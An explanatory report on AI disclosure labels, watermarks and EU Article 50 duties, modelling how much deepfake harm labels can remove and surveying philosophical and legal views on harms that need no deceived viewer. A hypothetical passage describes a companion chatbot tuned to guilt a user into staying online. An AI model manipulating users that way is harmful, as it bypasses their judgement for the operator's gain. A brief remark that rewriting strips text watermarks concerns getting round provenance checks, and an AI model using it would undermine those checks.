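# AI labels and disclosure notices, and the harms that do not depend on deception

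## Labels, provenance records and AI notices, and what they assume

An AI label is a visible mark indicating that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter a piece of content. Labels are among several measures that governments, platforms and AI companies adopted once generative AI could produce pictures, voices and prose that many people cannot tell from the real thing. The European Union made several of these measures compulsory in August 2026, and China, India and some US states have their own requirements. Each measure gives the public a fact about where something came from or who is speaking. The people who adopt these measures expect the public to judge and act better for knowing it.

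A label can therefore prevent a harm only to the extent that the harm depends on someone holding a false belief. If a father wires money because a cloned voice on the phone sounds like his daughter, his loss is a *deception-dependent harm*, one that would not occur if the relevant people knew that the content was fake or the speaker was an AI. A *deception-independent harm* occurs even when everyone concerned knows this. For example, someone who passes a fake nude picture of a colleague around an office may humiliate her even if everyone there knows it is fake. Many harms are a mix of the two, and how much of each is largely an empirical question.

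### Four kinds of measure

Most people have already come across visible AI labels. YouTube now adds them to AI-generated videos automatically. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives this as an example of platforms preparing for the new law.

A provenance record is machine-readable data, or a watermark, that shows where a file came from and how someone edited it. Viewers need software to see it. The simplest kind is metadata, a few lines of data inside a picture's file, which a screenshot does not copy. A watermark is part of the content itself, so it is harder to lose. Uuk (2026), for example, reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI company Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its chatbot, Claude, as the EU duties take effect.

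Mike Masnick explains the principle of text watermarking in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). A language model picks each word partly at random, and the company slightly raises the odds of certain words according to a key. No single word is enough to identify the text, but a long passage can be. Suppose the key favours half of the candidate words at every step. Ordinary text of 400 words would then contain about 200 favoured words, give or take about ten. A count of 240 would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 tries, so whoever holds the key can be fairly sure of the text's origin. In a text of 40 words, the same change in odds would produce 24 favoured words where chance would produce 20, which is weak evidence. Heavy rewriting can also remove the watermark from a long text.

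An AI-identity notice tells users that they are talking to an AI system. An airline's help desk might open a chat with "You are interacting with an AI system", sample wording from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

Warnings and fact-checks are older than generative AI and concern what a piece of content claims, regardless of who or what made it. For example, a note under a viral post may link to an article by journalists who found that the quoted speech never took place. The other three measures do not address whether content is true. Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a storm warning does not tell readers if it is accurate. Raphael Fischer, a TU Dortmund researcher interviewed in *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* (Rudl, 2026), says a label can show people whether somebody used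 AI, but not whether the result is correct, fair or reliable.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives disclosure duties to two groups. *Providers* develop AI systems, or have others develop them, and put them on the market under their own name. *Deployers* use AI systems professionally, as a newspaper or an advertising agency might. Both groups have had the duties below since 2 August 2026. The descriptions follow the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

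| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system | This is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person |
| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial | The system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the input |
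| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed that the system is operating | None beyond crime-related uses |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that the content is artificial | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that does not hamper enjoyment of the work |
| Deployer who publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is artificial | The text has had human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility |

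Every row also has an exception for certain uses that the law allows for fighting crime. In every row, people must get the information clearly and no later than their first interaction or exposure. A deployer who publishes a deepfake cannot rely on the provider's hidden watermark to meet this requirement, because viewers would need a special tool to find it. The European Commission also reads "obvious" narrowly, so a help-desk chatbot needs an AI-identity notice, although a coding assistant open only to professional developers does not.

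A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media is not a deployer and has no duty under the Act to label it, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page confirms. The provider of the tool must still mark the file. Platforms that only host other people's content have no labelling duty under Article 50 either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks already on a file. Other EU laws require the largest platforms to deal with the risks of such content.

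The transition period for machine-readable marking has ended. An amendment to the Act had given providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply, a rule that the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) places in Article 111(4). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, recorded the end of that grace period on the day. Old and new systems now fall under the same duty, though content from before 2 August does not need to be marked retroactively. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), describes a Polish office that opened on 28 October as the first fully established national enforcement body in the EU, and says officials are still writing the common technical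 standards for marking.

China has required visible labels on synthetic content and hidden labels in its metadata since September 2025. India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to require labels and embedded identifiers on synthetic media. In the United States, the requirements come from state law. California requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures and offer a detection tool, and California, New York and Utah require some chatbots to carry notices that they are AI.

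### From content to false belief to harm

The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives the reasoning behind these duties, which is that transparency helps people recognise AI content and so reduces the risk of deception and manipulation. This reasoning assumes that the harm depends on a false belief. A viewer takes a piece of content for something it is not, such as a recording of a real event or a message from a human being. Because of that belief, the viewer pays, votes, or thinks less of the person in the picture, and this harms the viewer or somebody else. A label prevents the harm by preventing the false belief, so it does nothing about harm that the content causes in other ways.

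The chain is a mostly fair description of the risks that the Commission names in its guidelines: impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. Fraud, for example, depends on the victim being mistaken. Manipulation fits less clearly, since a salesman can manipulate a customer who knows they are dealing with a salesman, and a chatbot might do the same to a user who knows it is a chatbot.

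The Act's definition of a deepfake also depends on false belief. In ordinary use, a deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, audio clip or video of a real person doing or saying something they did not, whether or not anyone believes it. The Act's definition also includes objects, places and events, but only covers content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". On the European Commission's reading, content may fall outside the definition when the foreseeable audience does not expect it to be authentic. This is sensible if the purpose of a label is to prevent deception. But a website that openly advertises its pictures of celebrities as fakes might then not have to label them, and the celebrities would be no better off because visitors knew the pictures were fake.

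The assumptions behind AI notices are more doubtful for AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The Commission considers a single notice at the start enough in most settings, but it expects periodic reminders where users may form emotional attachments or dependencies. This presumes that attachment grows when users forget they are talking to an AI. Perhaps it does, but users could also become attached while remembering it the whole time.

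### How much harm a label can remove

Four conditions must hold before a label prevents a harm, and each can take a value from 0 to 1:

- **c**, coverage: the share of exposures to the harmful content in which the label is present.
- **n**, noticing: the share of those exposures in which the viewer notices the label.
- **b**, belief: the share of those who notice the label who also believe it.
- **d**, the dependence share: the fraction of the harm that disappears once viewers know the truth about the content's origin.

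The share of harm removed is then

**c × n × b × d**

Out of 100 exposures, 100 × c carry a label, and 100 × c × n × b leave the viewer knowing the truth. In each of those cases, the label removes a fraction d of the harm that the exposure would otherwise have done.

The formula is a simplification made for this report. It assumes that the four factors are independent and that labels have no side effects, and neither assumption is quite true. The people with the worst intentions have the most reason to leave a label off. If 60 of every 100 cloned voices online carry a label, but the ten that fraudsters use carry none, overall coverage is 0.6 but coverage of the fraudsters' voices is 0. Labels may also lead viewers who are used to them to put more trust in a fake that lacks one. Masnick expects people hostile to AI to use watermark detectors against writers who use the technology reasonably,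 because a watermark shows only whether a writer used AI, not how.

With those reservations, the product can be illustrated with assumed values, none of them measured. Suppose labels are present 60% of the time, viewers notice 70% of them, and 80% of those who notice believe what they read. For a voice-clone fraud, d is set at 0.95, since almost nobody pays a voice they know is synthetic. For a *sexual deepfake*, a deepfake that shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without their consent, d is set at 0.05, on the assumption that nearly all of the injury remains when viewers know the picture is fake.

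| Stipulated case | c | n | b | d | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 32% |
| Sexual deepfake | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.7% |
| Voice-clone fraud, full coverage | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Sexual deepfake, full coverage | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.8% |
| Sexual deepfake, every label present, noticed and believed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
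| Voice-clone fraud, labels on one item in ten | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 5.3% |

Since c, n and b cannot exceed 1, the product cannot exceed d. For the sexual deepfake, better coverage raises the result from 1.7% to 2.8%, and perfection in all three factors raises it to 5%. Labels on cloned voices do slightly better than 5% even when they are rare and mediocre. To remove half of a harm, c × n × b must reach 0.5 divided by d. That is about 0.53 for the fraud, which is demanding but possible, and 10 for the sexual deepfake, which no labelling law can achieve. These results depend on d. If 40% of the injury from sexual deepfakes came from viewers who thought they were real, the ceiling would rise to 40% and labels would deserve much more attention.

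A high d does not guarantee that a label will work either. The fraudster who telephones the father will not say that the voice is synthetic. A provider's watermark may survive in the audio, but the father cannot hear it. For machine-readable marks, the Commission treats "first exposure" as the moment when a person wants to verify the content and opens a detection tool, which a frightened parent is unlikely to do during a call. The harm here depends almost wholly on deception, but the label still fails because c and n are too low. Engineers and regulators can work on raising both, for instance by having telephone networks check for marks automatically.

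### What else labels are for

Regulators value labels for supporting informed choice as well as for preventing harm. The European Commission states on its policy page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, that people should know when they are dealing with AI so that they can make informed decisions and calibrate their trust. Informed choice has value even when ignorance would cause no harm. For example, a listener who prefers human musicians has an interest in knowing that a machine composed a song, even though the song does them no harm.

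Labels may also protect trust in genuine media. If AI content were reliably labeled, viewers would have more reason to believe an unlabeled photograph. This benefit depends on labeling nearly all AI content, because viewers can infer little from a missing label when many fakes also lack one.

Traceability is the benefit most relevant to harms with a low d. The Commission says machine-readable marks benefit researchers, journalists, platforms and public authorities, among others, and it expects the marks to help very large platforms identify and assess the risks that AI content creates on their services. A watermark might help a platform find and remove copies of a sexual deepfake, whatever viewers believed about it. However, the marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and the Commission's guidelines advise against processing information about the creator for this purpose. None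 of these benefits is counted in c × n × b × d, so a low product is a poor argument for abolishing labels.

Few people claim that labels address every harm. Fischer calls the labelling duty a sensible building block. The European Commission states that a label does not affect whether content is legal, and that a labelled deepfake may still break the criminal law. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make sexual deepfakes rather than relying on labels, citing the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life.

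The official language goes further in one place, where the Commission's guidelines list human dignity among the values that transparency will help to uphold. This is plausible for someone who was fooled into confiding in a chatbot, since people can resent being fooled even when they lose nothing by it. It is much less clear what a label does for the dignity of a woman shown in a fake nude picture, who knew from the start that it was fake.

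## Philosophical arguments on which harms require a deceived viewer

A thought experiment helps separate the harms that labels can address from those they can't. Suppose that every viewer, the person depicted and every third party knew from the start that a piece of AI content was fake, or that the speaker was a machine, while the content, its audience and their comments stayed the same. Any harm that remains does not depend on deception, and the fraction of the original harm that disappears is the dependence share, d.

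"Knew" has to include knowing what other people know. A woman and all her colleagues may know that a nude picture of her is fake, but if she cannot tell whether they know, she will still dread going in to work because they might believe it is real. The test should therefore assume common knowledge, where nobody is in doubt about what anyone else thinks. No real label achieves this, so the test shows the most that a perfect label could do.

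Harming someone also differs from wronging them. Something harms a person when it sets back their interests, such as their health, income or peace of mind. It wrongs them when it breaches a claim they have on others. A trespasser who walks through an empty house and leaves no trace, for example, wrongs the owner without harming them. The dependence share measures harm, while several of the philosophers below are arguing about wrongs.

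### Sorting the harms

| Case | Whose false belief does the damage | What remains when everyone knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | The person who pays | Almost nothing | Dependent |
| Fabricated evidence | A judge, employer or voter | The cost of checking | Dependent |
| Damaged reputation | People who deal with the person depicted | Ridicule and unpleasant associations | Partly dependent |
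| Sexual deepfake | Any viewers who take it for real | Humiliation and loss of control over one's image | Mostly independent |
| Mocking or racist depiction | Usually nobody | Contempt, and its effect on the target's standing | Independent |
| Persuasion by argument | Nobody, unless the argument relies on the speaker's experience | The argument | Independent |
| Attachment to a chatbot | A user who takes it for a person | The attachment of users who know it is an AI | Partly dependent |

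Fraud is the clearest case, as with the father and the cloned voice. Companies are targets too. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter mentions criminals who faked audio of chief executives asking for urgent cash transfers.

Fabricated evidence also does harm only if it deceives, since a court that knows a recording is fake will disregard it. De Ruiter discusses a less direct harm to evidence, the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. This harm would also disappear if everyone knew the truth about every recording, but labelling the fakes is not enough, because viewers would also need to know which recordings are genuine. De Ruiter thinks disclosing a deepfake might even add to the doubt by reminding viewers that they could not have spotted it themselves.

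Harm to reputation requires a deceived viewer in some cases but not in others. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes the case of Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, a governor of Jakarta. Someone cut a single word from a recording of his speech, an edit that required no AI, and made him seem to criticise the Koran. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. The damage depended on an audience that took the edited clip for the real speech.

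Rini and Cohen also argue that a fake can hurt a politician even when hardly anyone believes it. They start from a legend about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, just to make him deny it. In their updated version, the rumour is a deepfake that most viewers realise is probably fake. But comedians joke about it, journalists hint at it and hecklers turn up in pig costumes, until the candidate calls a press conference. They call this *illocutionary harm*. Somebody has abused the candidate as a speaker by forcing him to make a statement he did not want to make.

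The example is persuasive, but it assumes that some people are unsure whether the deepfake is real, since otherwise the candidate would have no reason to deny it. Rini and Cohen's example of the actress Portia de Rossi is similar. In 2001 a tabloid published photographs of her with her girlfriend, when she had not spoken publicly about her sexuality. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had also made a deepfake of her announcing that she was a lesbian. Respectable newspapers would have reported the announcement unless she denied it, so she would have had to lie or confirm it. A label that the newspapers trusted would have let her stay silent. Forced denial therefore depends partly on deception, or at least on doubt. A label would do little to stop the jokes and the pig costumes, which depend on neither.

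De Ruiter quotes several women who told a journalist about finding themselves in sexual deepfakes. Amy worried that people might believe the video was of her, and Kate found hers horribly believable. But Kate also described panic at having no control over how others used her image, and Tina said it felt "weird and gross" to see her own face there. A perfect label would relieve the fear that viewers will believe the video, but not these other reactions. Both kinds of concern also appear in *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper from the campaign group Control AI. It defines deepfakes as content that a reasonable person would mistake for real, yet the victims it describes complain of sexual objectification and of losing control over how others portray their bodies. Neither complaint requires a deceived viewer.

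Mockery can also cause harm without deceiving anyone. If someone generates a video of a minister from an ethnic minority as a zoo animal, viewers know that it is fake. Such a video is often merely offensive, and offence is not always harm. If it were, a politician's annoyance at any good caricature would count as harm. The video does harm if, for example, colleagues then treat the minister with less respect, or other members of the minority stay out of politics because they expect the same treatment. Requiring such effects means that fewer videos count as harmful, but the harm still does not depend on deception, because the effects occur among people who know that the video is fake.

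The strength of an argument depends on its premises and logic, whoever wrote it. If a chatbot uses cherry-picked figures to talk someone out of a vaccination, the harm comes from the figures, and an AI-identity notice does not correct them. Testimony, by contrast, depends on who is giving it. "I nursed on that ward for twenty years" supports what follows only if the writer did nurse there, so a reader who learns that a machine wrote it loses a reason to believe the rest.

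A user's attachment to a chatbot depends on deception if she thinks she is writing to a human, but not if she knows she is using a companion app. A user who knows her companion is software may still believe, perhaps wrongly, that it misses her when she logs off. A notice that she is talking to an AI gives her no reason to drop this belief, because the belief is about what the AI is like, not whether it is an AI.

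### Whose belief matters

In most of these cases the viewer might be deceived and the person depicted knows the truth, but Rini and Cohen describe a case in which they are the same person. A friend shows a woman a video of herself in a pub a year ago, slightly drunk, saying cruel things about someone they both know. She does not remember it and nobody else ever sees the clip, but she may well believe it. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which participants who watched doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions, and many made up plausible reasons for having cheated. Rini and Cohen's worst case is *panoptic gaslighting*, a campaign of many slightly altered clips that leads the victim to distrust her memory altogether.

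A label would prevent most of the harm if this woman believed it, even if nobody else did, but it would be useless if it convinced everyone except her. The woman shown in a sexual deepfake, by contrast, always knew the image was fake, so a label can help her only by changing what other people think.

Blackmail with a fake sex video is harder to classify. The victim knows the video is fake, but the blackmail works because she expects her family or employer to believe it, so a label that only she sees does not help her. A guarantee that they would recognise the fake would help her a good deal, but she may still not want them to watch it at all. The value of d for a piece of content therefore depends on who learns the truth, and a label that reaches the wrong audience can fail even when the harm depends entirely on deception.

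### A deepfake that nobody else sees

Philosophers have concentrated on a case that involves no deception. Carl Öhman introduced it in 2020, and Kirkpatrick (2026) uses it in *Deepfakes at Face Value*. A woman, A, puts pictures and videos of herself online, and B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that nobody else, including A, can ever see the video or learn that it exists. B, the only viewer, knows it is fake. Öhman claims that most people would still say B does something wrong.

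The difficulty is to explain why, without condemning private fantasy as well. Öhman's "pervert's dilemma" consists of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong, even in this case.
- Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
- In this case, there is no morally relevant difference between the deepfake and the fantasy.

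An obvious reply, made by a blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), is that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, is a file that people can easily share and use to humiliate and intimidate. Öhman excluded this possibility by including a guarantee in his example that the file would stay secret. No real technology offers such a guarantee, since thieves steal phones and angry former partners post files, so the reply is probably good enough for practical purposes. But it makes B's fault recklessness, so A would have no complaint if B really could keep the file secret for ever.

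Öhman's own solution is that deepfake pornography belongs to a social system that degrades women, and that even a private example takes its moral significance from that system. Kirkpatrick agrees that this helps explain how serious the practice is, but he asks readers to imagine that the victim is a rich, white, heterosexual man, and expects most of them to think that B has wronged him too. Benn (2025) similarly argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that a harm to women as a group does not explain what the particular person in the video can object to. Kirkpatrick's example is not decisive, since Öhman himself thinks that a famous actress has a more legitimate objection than a male politician. Benn's point is harder to answer, since A presumably objects to B's video because it is of her.

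In *Video on demand*, Keith Raymond Harris (2021) looks for a psychological difference between deepfakes and fantasies. He argues that watching a video can create mental associations that fall short of belief but can still harm the person depicted. For instance, a manager who has watched a sexual deepfake of an employee may find it harder to take her seriously in a meeting, even though he knows the video was fake. If video affects the mind more strongly than imagination does, B's deepfake differs morally from a fantasy. Harris offers this as a partial answer. It doesn't cover every case, since someone who has rehearsed a fantasy every night for a year may well have stronger associations than someone who watched a clip once and deleted it.

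His argument matters more for deepfakes that circulate. Harris points out that viewers judge a video by its source as well as by how real it looks, so they can disbelieve footage that looks perfect. A successful label also leads viewers to disbelieve realistic footage. They see a video of a senator taking a bribe, read that it is AI-made, and believe the label, but perhaps still feel a little distrust the next time the senator speaks. This psychological claim needs evidence, such as the study Petrova (2026) reports, in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected a fake.

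### Authority, identity and consent

Kirkpatrick argues that B wrongs A even though he does not harm her. In his view, people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their face and voice, and this interest matters for its own sake, not only because it protects their income or reputation. Overriding it wrongs them even if nothing bad follows, just as secretly breaking a promise not to photograph a friend wrongs the friend. B overrides A's interest by using her features as material for a performance she never gave. An unauthorised deepfake therefore wrongs the person it depicts, regardless of who sees it or what they believe.

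Kirkpatrick supports this with the example of a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before she can, B steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B has received only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because the payment was hers to authorise. Kirkpatrick compares this to a deepfake that copies, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor actually performed and released. The deepfake reveals nothing new and gives no false impression of what the actor has done. Kirkpatrick thinks that it still wrongs the actor, and that a disclaimer would not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible.

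The analogy with forgery is weaker for labelled deepfakes than Kirkpatrick allows. He is right that forging a signature remains wrong even if the bank recognises the fake, but the forger was trying to fool the bank. Someone who publishes a labelled deepfake is more like B, who copies A's signature onto a sheet of paper and writes "copied by B" underneath. A might find this creepy, but B has not exercised any authority that belongs to her. If a labelled deepfake is a serious wrong, it must be because of what it shows or because it uses the depicted person's face, and the comparison with forgery adds little.

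Kirkpatrick's account also has to allow ordinary uses of other people's images. A customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, a hobbyist paints a celebrity, an animator draws an embarrassing caricature of a politician, and someone looks at a yearbook photograph while having a sexual fantasy. None of them asks permission, and none seems to do anything wrong. Kirkpatrick answers that painters and cartoonists *depict* a person by interpreting what they see through their own skill, whereas a deepfake *simulates* the person, because an algorithm processes their features to produce a new performance. A fantasy makes no object in the outside world, so it falls outside the rules that people can reasonably impose on each other.

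Kirkpatrick's account has some odd results. It seems to make an AI-generated crude cartoon of the prime minister a clearer wrong than a photorealistic nude of a colleague that someone spent a month painting. The painter used his own skill and merely depicted her, whereas the cartoon involved an algorithm processing a real face. Yet the colleague would hardly be comforted to learn that the nude was painted by hand. The content of the picture, and perhaps how real it looks, seems to matter more to her than the tool.

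Satire is a further problem for Kirkpatrick's account, because a satirist needs a recognisable target, who will often refuse consent. De Ruiter describes a 2018 video, made to warn people about deepfakes, in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump until a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. On Kirkpatrick's account, such a video would wrong any president who had not agreed to it. He could reply that political speech is sometimes important enough to outweigh this wrong, which is roughly the approach taken by laws with exceptions for satire.

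Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share his intuition about the private deepfake, and calls this a "genuine intuition stalemate". Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whose work he discusses, do not think it obvious that making such a video and keeping it private is inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick's argument may explain what people who already object to the video are objecting to, but it gives Story and Jenkins little reason to change their minds.

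De Ruiter ties the wrong more closely to identity. She begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use other people merely as a means, and adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people do not just have bodies but *are* their bodies. Others recognise a person by her face and voice and form their idea of her through them. Someone who makes hyper-realistic footage of her doing things she would object to therefore ignores her will and also interferes with how her identity takes shape among other people. De Ruiter concludes that there is a right to *digital self-representation*. The right covers only hyper-realistic footage, so an ordinary caricature does not violate it.

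De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person depicted would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. A label deals only with deception. In one of her examples, an extremist politician's team secretly orders a deepfake in which he makes inflammatory remarks about a minority. He has consented, and the recording is clearly recognisable as a deepfake, so that he can deny responsibility for the remarks while gaining votes from rising ethnic tensions. The deepfake is wrong even though nobody is deceived about its origin, because of what he and his team are trying to do with it.

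De Ruiter's account helps less with Öhman's private case, where A's identity among other people does not change. It also gives labels a larger role than Kirkpatrick's does, because a sexual deepfake that everyone knows is fake presumably changes how people see a woman less than one they believe is real. De Ruiter still holds that the video would wrong the woman even if she were the only person to see it, and Tina's reaction to seeing her own face gives this some support.

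Rini and Cohen object to deepfake pornography as a form of *virtual domination*. They report that on the forum where deepfakes first spread, users requested videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts as casually as people order pizza toppings. The users knew the videos were fake. They wanted to see a specific woman do whatever they demanded, and a label would not have made the videos less satisfying. The charge is most convincing when the woman knows about the video or when men trade such requests in a group, because she then has to live among people who treat her body as theirs to arrange. It is less convincing in Öhman's private case, where the viewer has power only over a picture and the person it depicts is as free as before.

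Benn's argument is narrower and in some ways the strongest. Consenting to sex does not mean consenting to a recording of it, which is why people who hide cameras in holiday flats wrong their guests even if there is nothing wrong with the sex itself. Making pornography of someone therefore requires separate consent. An image can be "of" a person because she is identifiable in it or because it derives from a photograph of her, and a deepfake normally meets both conditions. So it requires her consent, whether or not it shows anything true. Benn denies that the wrong is a breach of privacy, since the video reveals nothing about the woman's private life.

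Benn ties the consent requirement to pornography, which avoids most of the trouble over haircuts and political cartoons. The choice of tool also matters little, since people have retouched photographs since the nineteenth century and no sharp line separates a photograph from a doctored image. The argument probably does condemn a photorealistic nude painted by hand, which many people would accept. Benn admits that the link between a person's photograph and a pornographic picture can be too weak. If the photograph supplies only a single pixel, used for the skin colour, the person perhaps has no claim, and Benn leaves open where the line falls. A sceptic could also ask why sexual images need special consent. Benn relies on the comparison with sexual acts, so the argument will persuade only those who think that making an image of someone is enough like doing something to them.

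### Deceiving and manipulating

To deceive people is to make them accept something false as true. De Ruiter notes that an attempt counts as deception only if it succeeds. A deepfake that everyone recognises as fake therefore deceives nobody, but it may still manipulate its viewers. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but they usually mean influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving the person reasons to weigh. Guilt, flattery and repetition can all work this way on someone who has the facts right.

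Suppose a company has tuned a companion chatbot to keep its users talking. When a user says goodnight, it replies that the evening will be lonely without her. She knows it is an AI, and a notice at the top of her screen labels it as one. She stays for another hour because leaving feels unkind. The company has manipulated her without deceiving her about what she is talking to.

The user may feel guilty about leaving without believing anything false, such as that software gets lonely, because people often feel guilt they know to be groundless. Even if she does hold a false belief, it concerns the chatbot's feelings, and an AI-identity notice does not correct it. An *intent disclosure*, which states what a system or its operator is trying to get the user to think or do, would be more relevant. If she read that the company had designed the app to prolong conversations, she would have a reason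 to discount the chatbot's remark about loneliness, though she might stay anyway.

Some techniques would combine deception and manipulation. De Ruiter reports a suggestion that software could soon alter a live broadcast of a campaign speech so that the people behind the candidate seem to frown or look bored. Viewers would be wrong about the crowd, though hardly aware of having thought about it, and would come away with a poor impression of the candidate. A label on the broadcast could correct the mistake about the crowd but might not remove the impression.

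No thought experiment can decide that, or how large any of these harms is. The counterfactual test gives good reason to think that d, the share of the harm that depends on deception, is below 1 for sexual deepfakes, because some of the humiliation would survive full knowledge. But it cannot show whether d is 0.05 or 0.5. That depends on how much of the distress of women like Kate and Amy came from the fear that people would believe the videos, which we cannot work out by reasoning alone. The associations Harris describes might end a political career or fade by the next morning. Even the claim that most people would condemn B is a guess about public opinion, which surveys about labelled sexual deepfakes can help to check.

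## How laws treat a disclaimer on fake content

Legislators who ban sexual deepfakes have to decide whether a maker can escape punishment by labelling the picture as fake. A *disclaimer defence* exempts content from a legal ban if it carries a clear notice that it is fake. This makes sense if the harm comes from fooling viewers, but if it comes from what the picture shows, the defence excuses the maker even though the notice does little for the victim. Whether lawmakers allow the defence is therefore some evidence of what they think the harm is.

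It is indirect evidence, though. Legislatures copy wording from one another, sometimes from statutes on a different subject. In the United States they also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish speech. Drafters may have included a disclaimer defence only because they feared a court would strike down a broader law.

### Belief, appearance and content

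*Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* (Mohlin, 2025) lists 22 US states with criminal laws on sexual deepfakes and compares how they define the forbidden image. Some legislatures define it by how it was made, but such definitions date quickly. Delaware's, for example, names a type of image generator that newer models have largely displaced. The more revealing contrast is between definitions based on realism, which cover images a reasonable person would take for authentic, and definitions based on output, which depend on what the image shows.

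California's definition covers only images that would cause a reasonable person to believe they are authentic pictures of the person depicted. South Dakota's wording is almost the same, except that the reasonable person must "mistakenly" believe it. Louisiana goes further and excludes any material with "a clear disclosure visible throughout the duration of the recording", provided a reasonable person would understand from it that the events are not real. A man who posts a fake sex video of his former girlfriend with a permanent caption saying it is fake has therefore not committed Louisiana's deepfake offence, although he may have broken other laws. If someone else crops out the caption and reposts the video, his defence still seems to hold, even though later viewers may believe the video is real.

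Florida's statute defines the pictures it covers by what they show: an identifiable person with somebody else's nude body parts or computer-generated ones, or in sexual conduct that never took place. Under the statute, a disclaimer "is not a defense". Mohlin thinks legislatures should include such a sentence so that defendants cannot even argue that a disclaimer excuses them, though the sentence may look unnecessary because a caption does not change what a picture shows.

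California's statute does not say that a disclaimer is no defence, and a label would probably help a defendant there. The offence depends on whether the image would lead a reasonable person to believe it is authentic, and a reasonable person would believe a clear label saying it is fake. Defining the offence by realism can therefore create a disclaimer defence that nobody in the legislature discussed.

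Mohlin suspects that lawmakers copied the realism test for election deepfakes into laws on sexual deepfakes. California and Alabama each use practically the same test for both. Texas law at first covered a sexual deepfake video only if it was "created with the intent to deceive", but now uses a test of how authentic the image looks. Mohlin argues that an election deepfake harms the public by misinforming it, so it does harm only if it is realistic enough to fool people. The makers of sexual deepfakes mostly want gratification, and their audience knows the images are fabricated.

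Mohlin's main example is the set of sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. Users viewed them more than 45 million times, although the images put Swift in settings so implausible that few people can have believed them. Disbelief therefore does not stop people from looking. But the view count does not measure how much worse the injury would have been if viewers had believed the images, so Mohlin's claim that disclaimers do not reduce the harm goes further than her evidence. She does not need that claim, because even if a label removed half the injury, the rest could still be serious enough to punish.

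Definitions by output carry the opposite risk of covering pictures that hardly anyone wants to ban. In 1984 *The Nation* printed a David Levine cartoon of Henry Kissinger, naked, having sex with a figure whose head was a globe. Mohlin points out that a digitally drawn version would be illegal under Indiana's statute, which covers explicit images created or modified with software. Her own proposal requires a realistic depiction, which excludes cartoons, but the depiction doesn't have to pass for a real photograph. The Swift images fall between a cartoon and a convincing fake, because they looked realistic but their settings showed they were fake.

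### Two federal texts with nearly the same definition

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent. A digital forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered by technological means and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The Congressional Research Service notes that the offence covers most online applications and services. It does not cover matters of public concern, or anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The publisher must also intend or cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

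The maximum sentence for publishing a fake intimate picture is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, the same as for a real one. A real picture deceives nobody, so Congress can hardly have thought that a fake one harms its victim mainly by deceiving people. The law is more lenient about fakes only for threats. Threatening to publish a fake picture of an adult carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for a real one.

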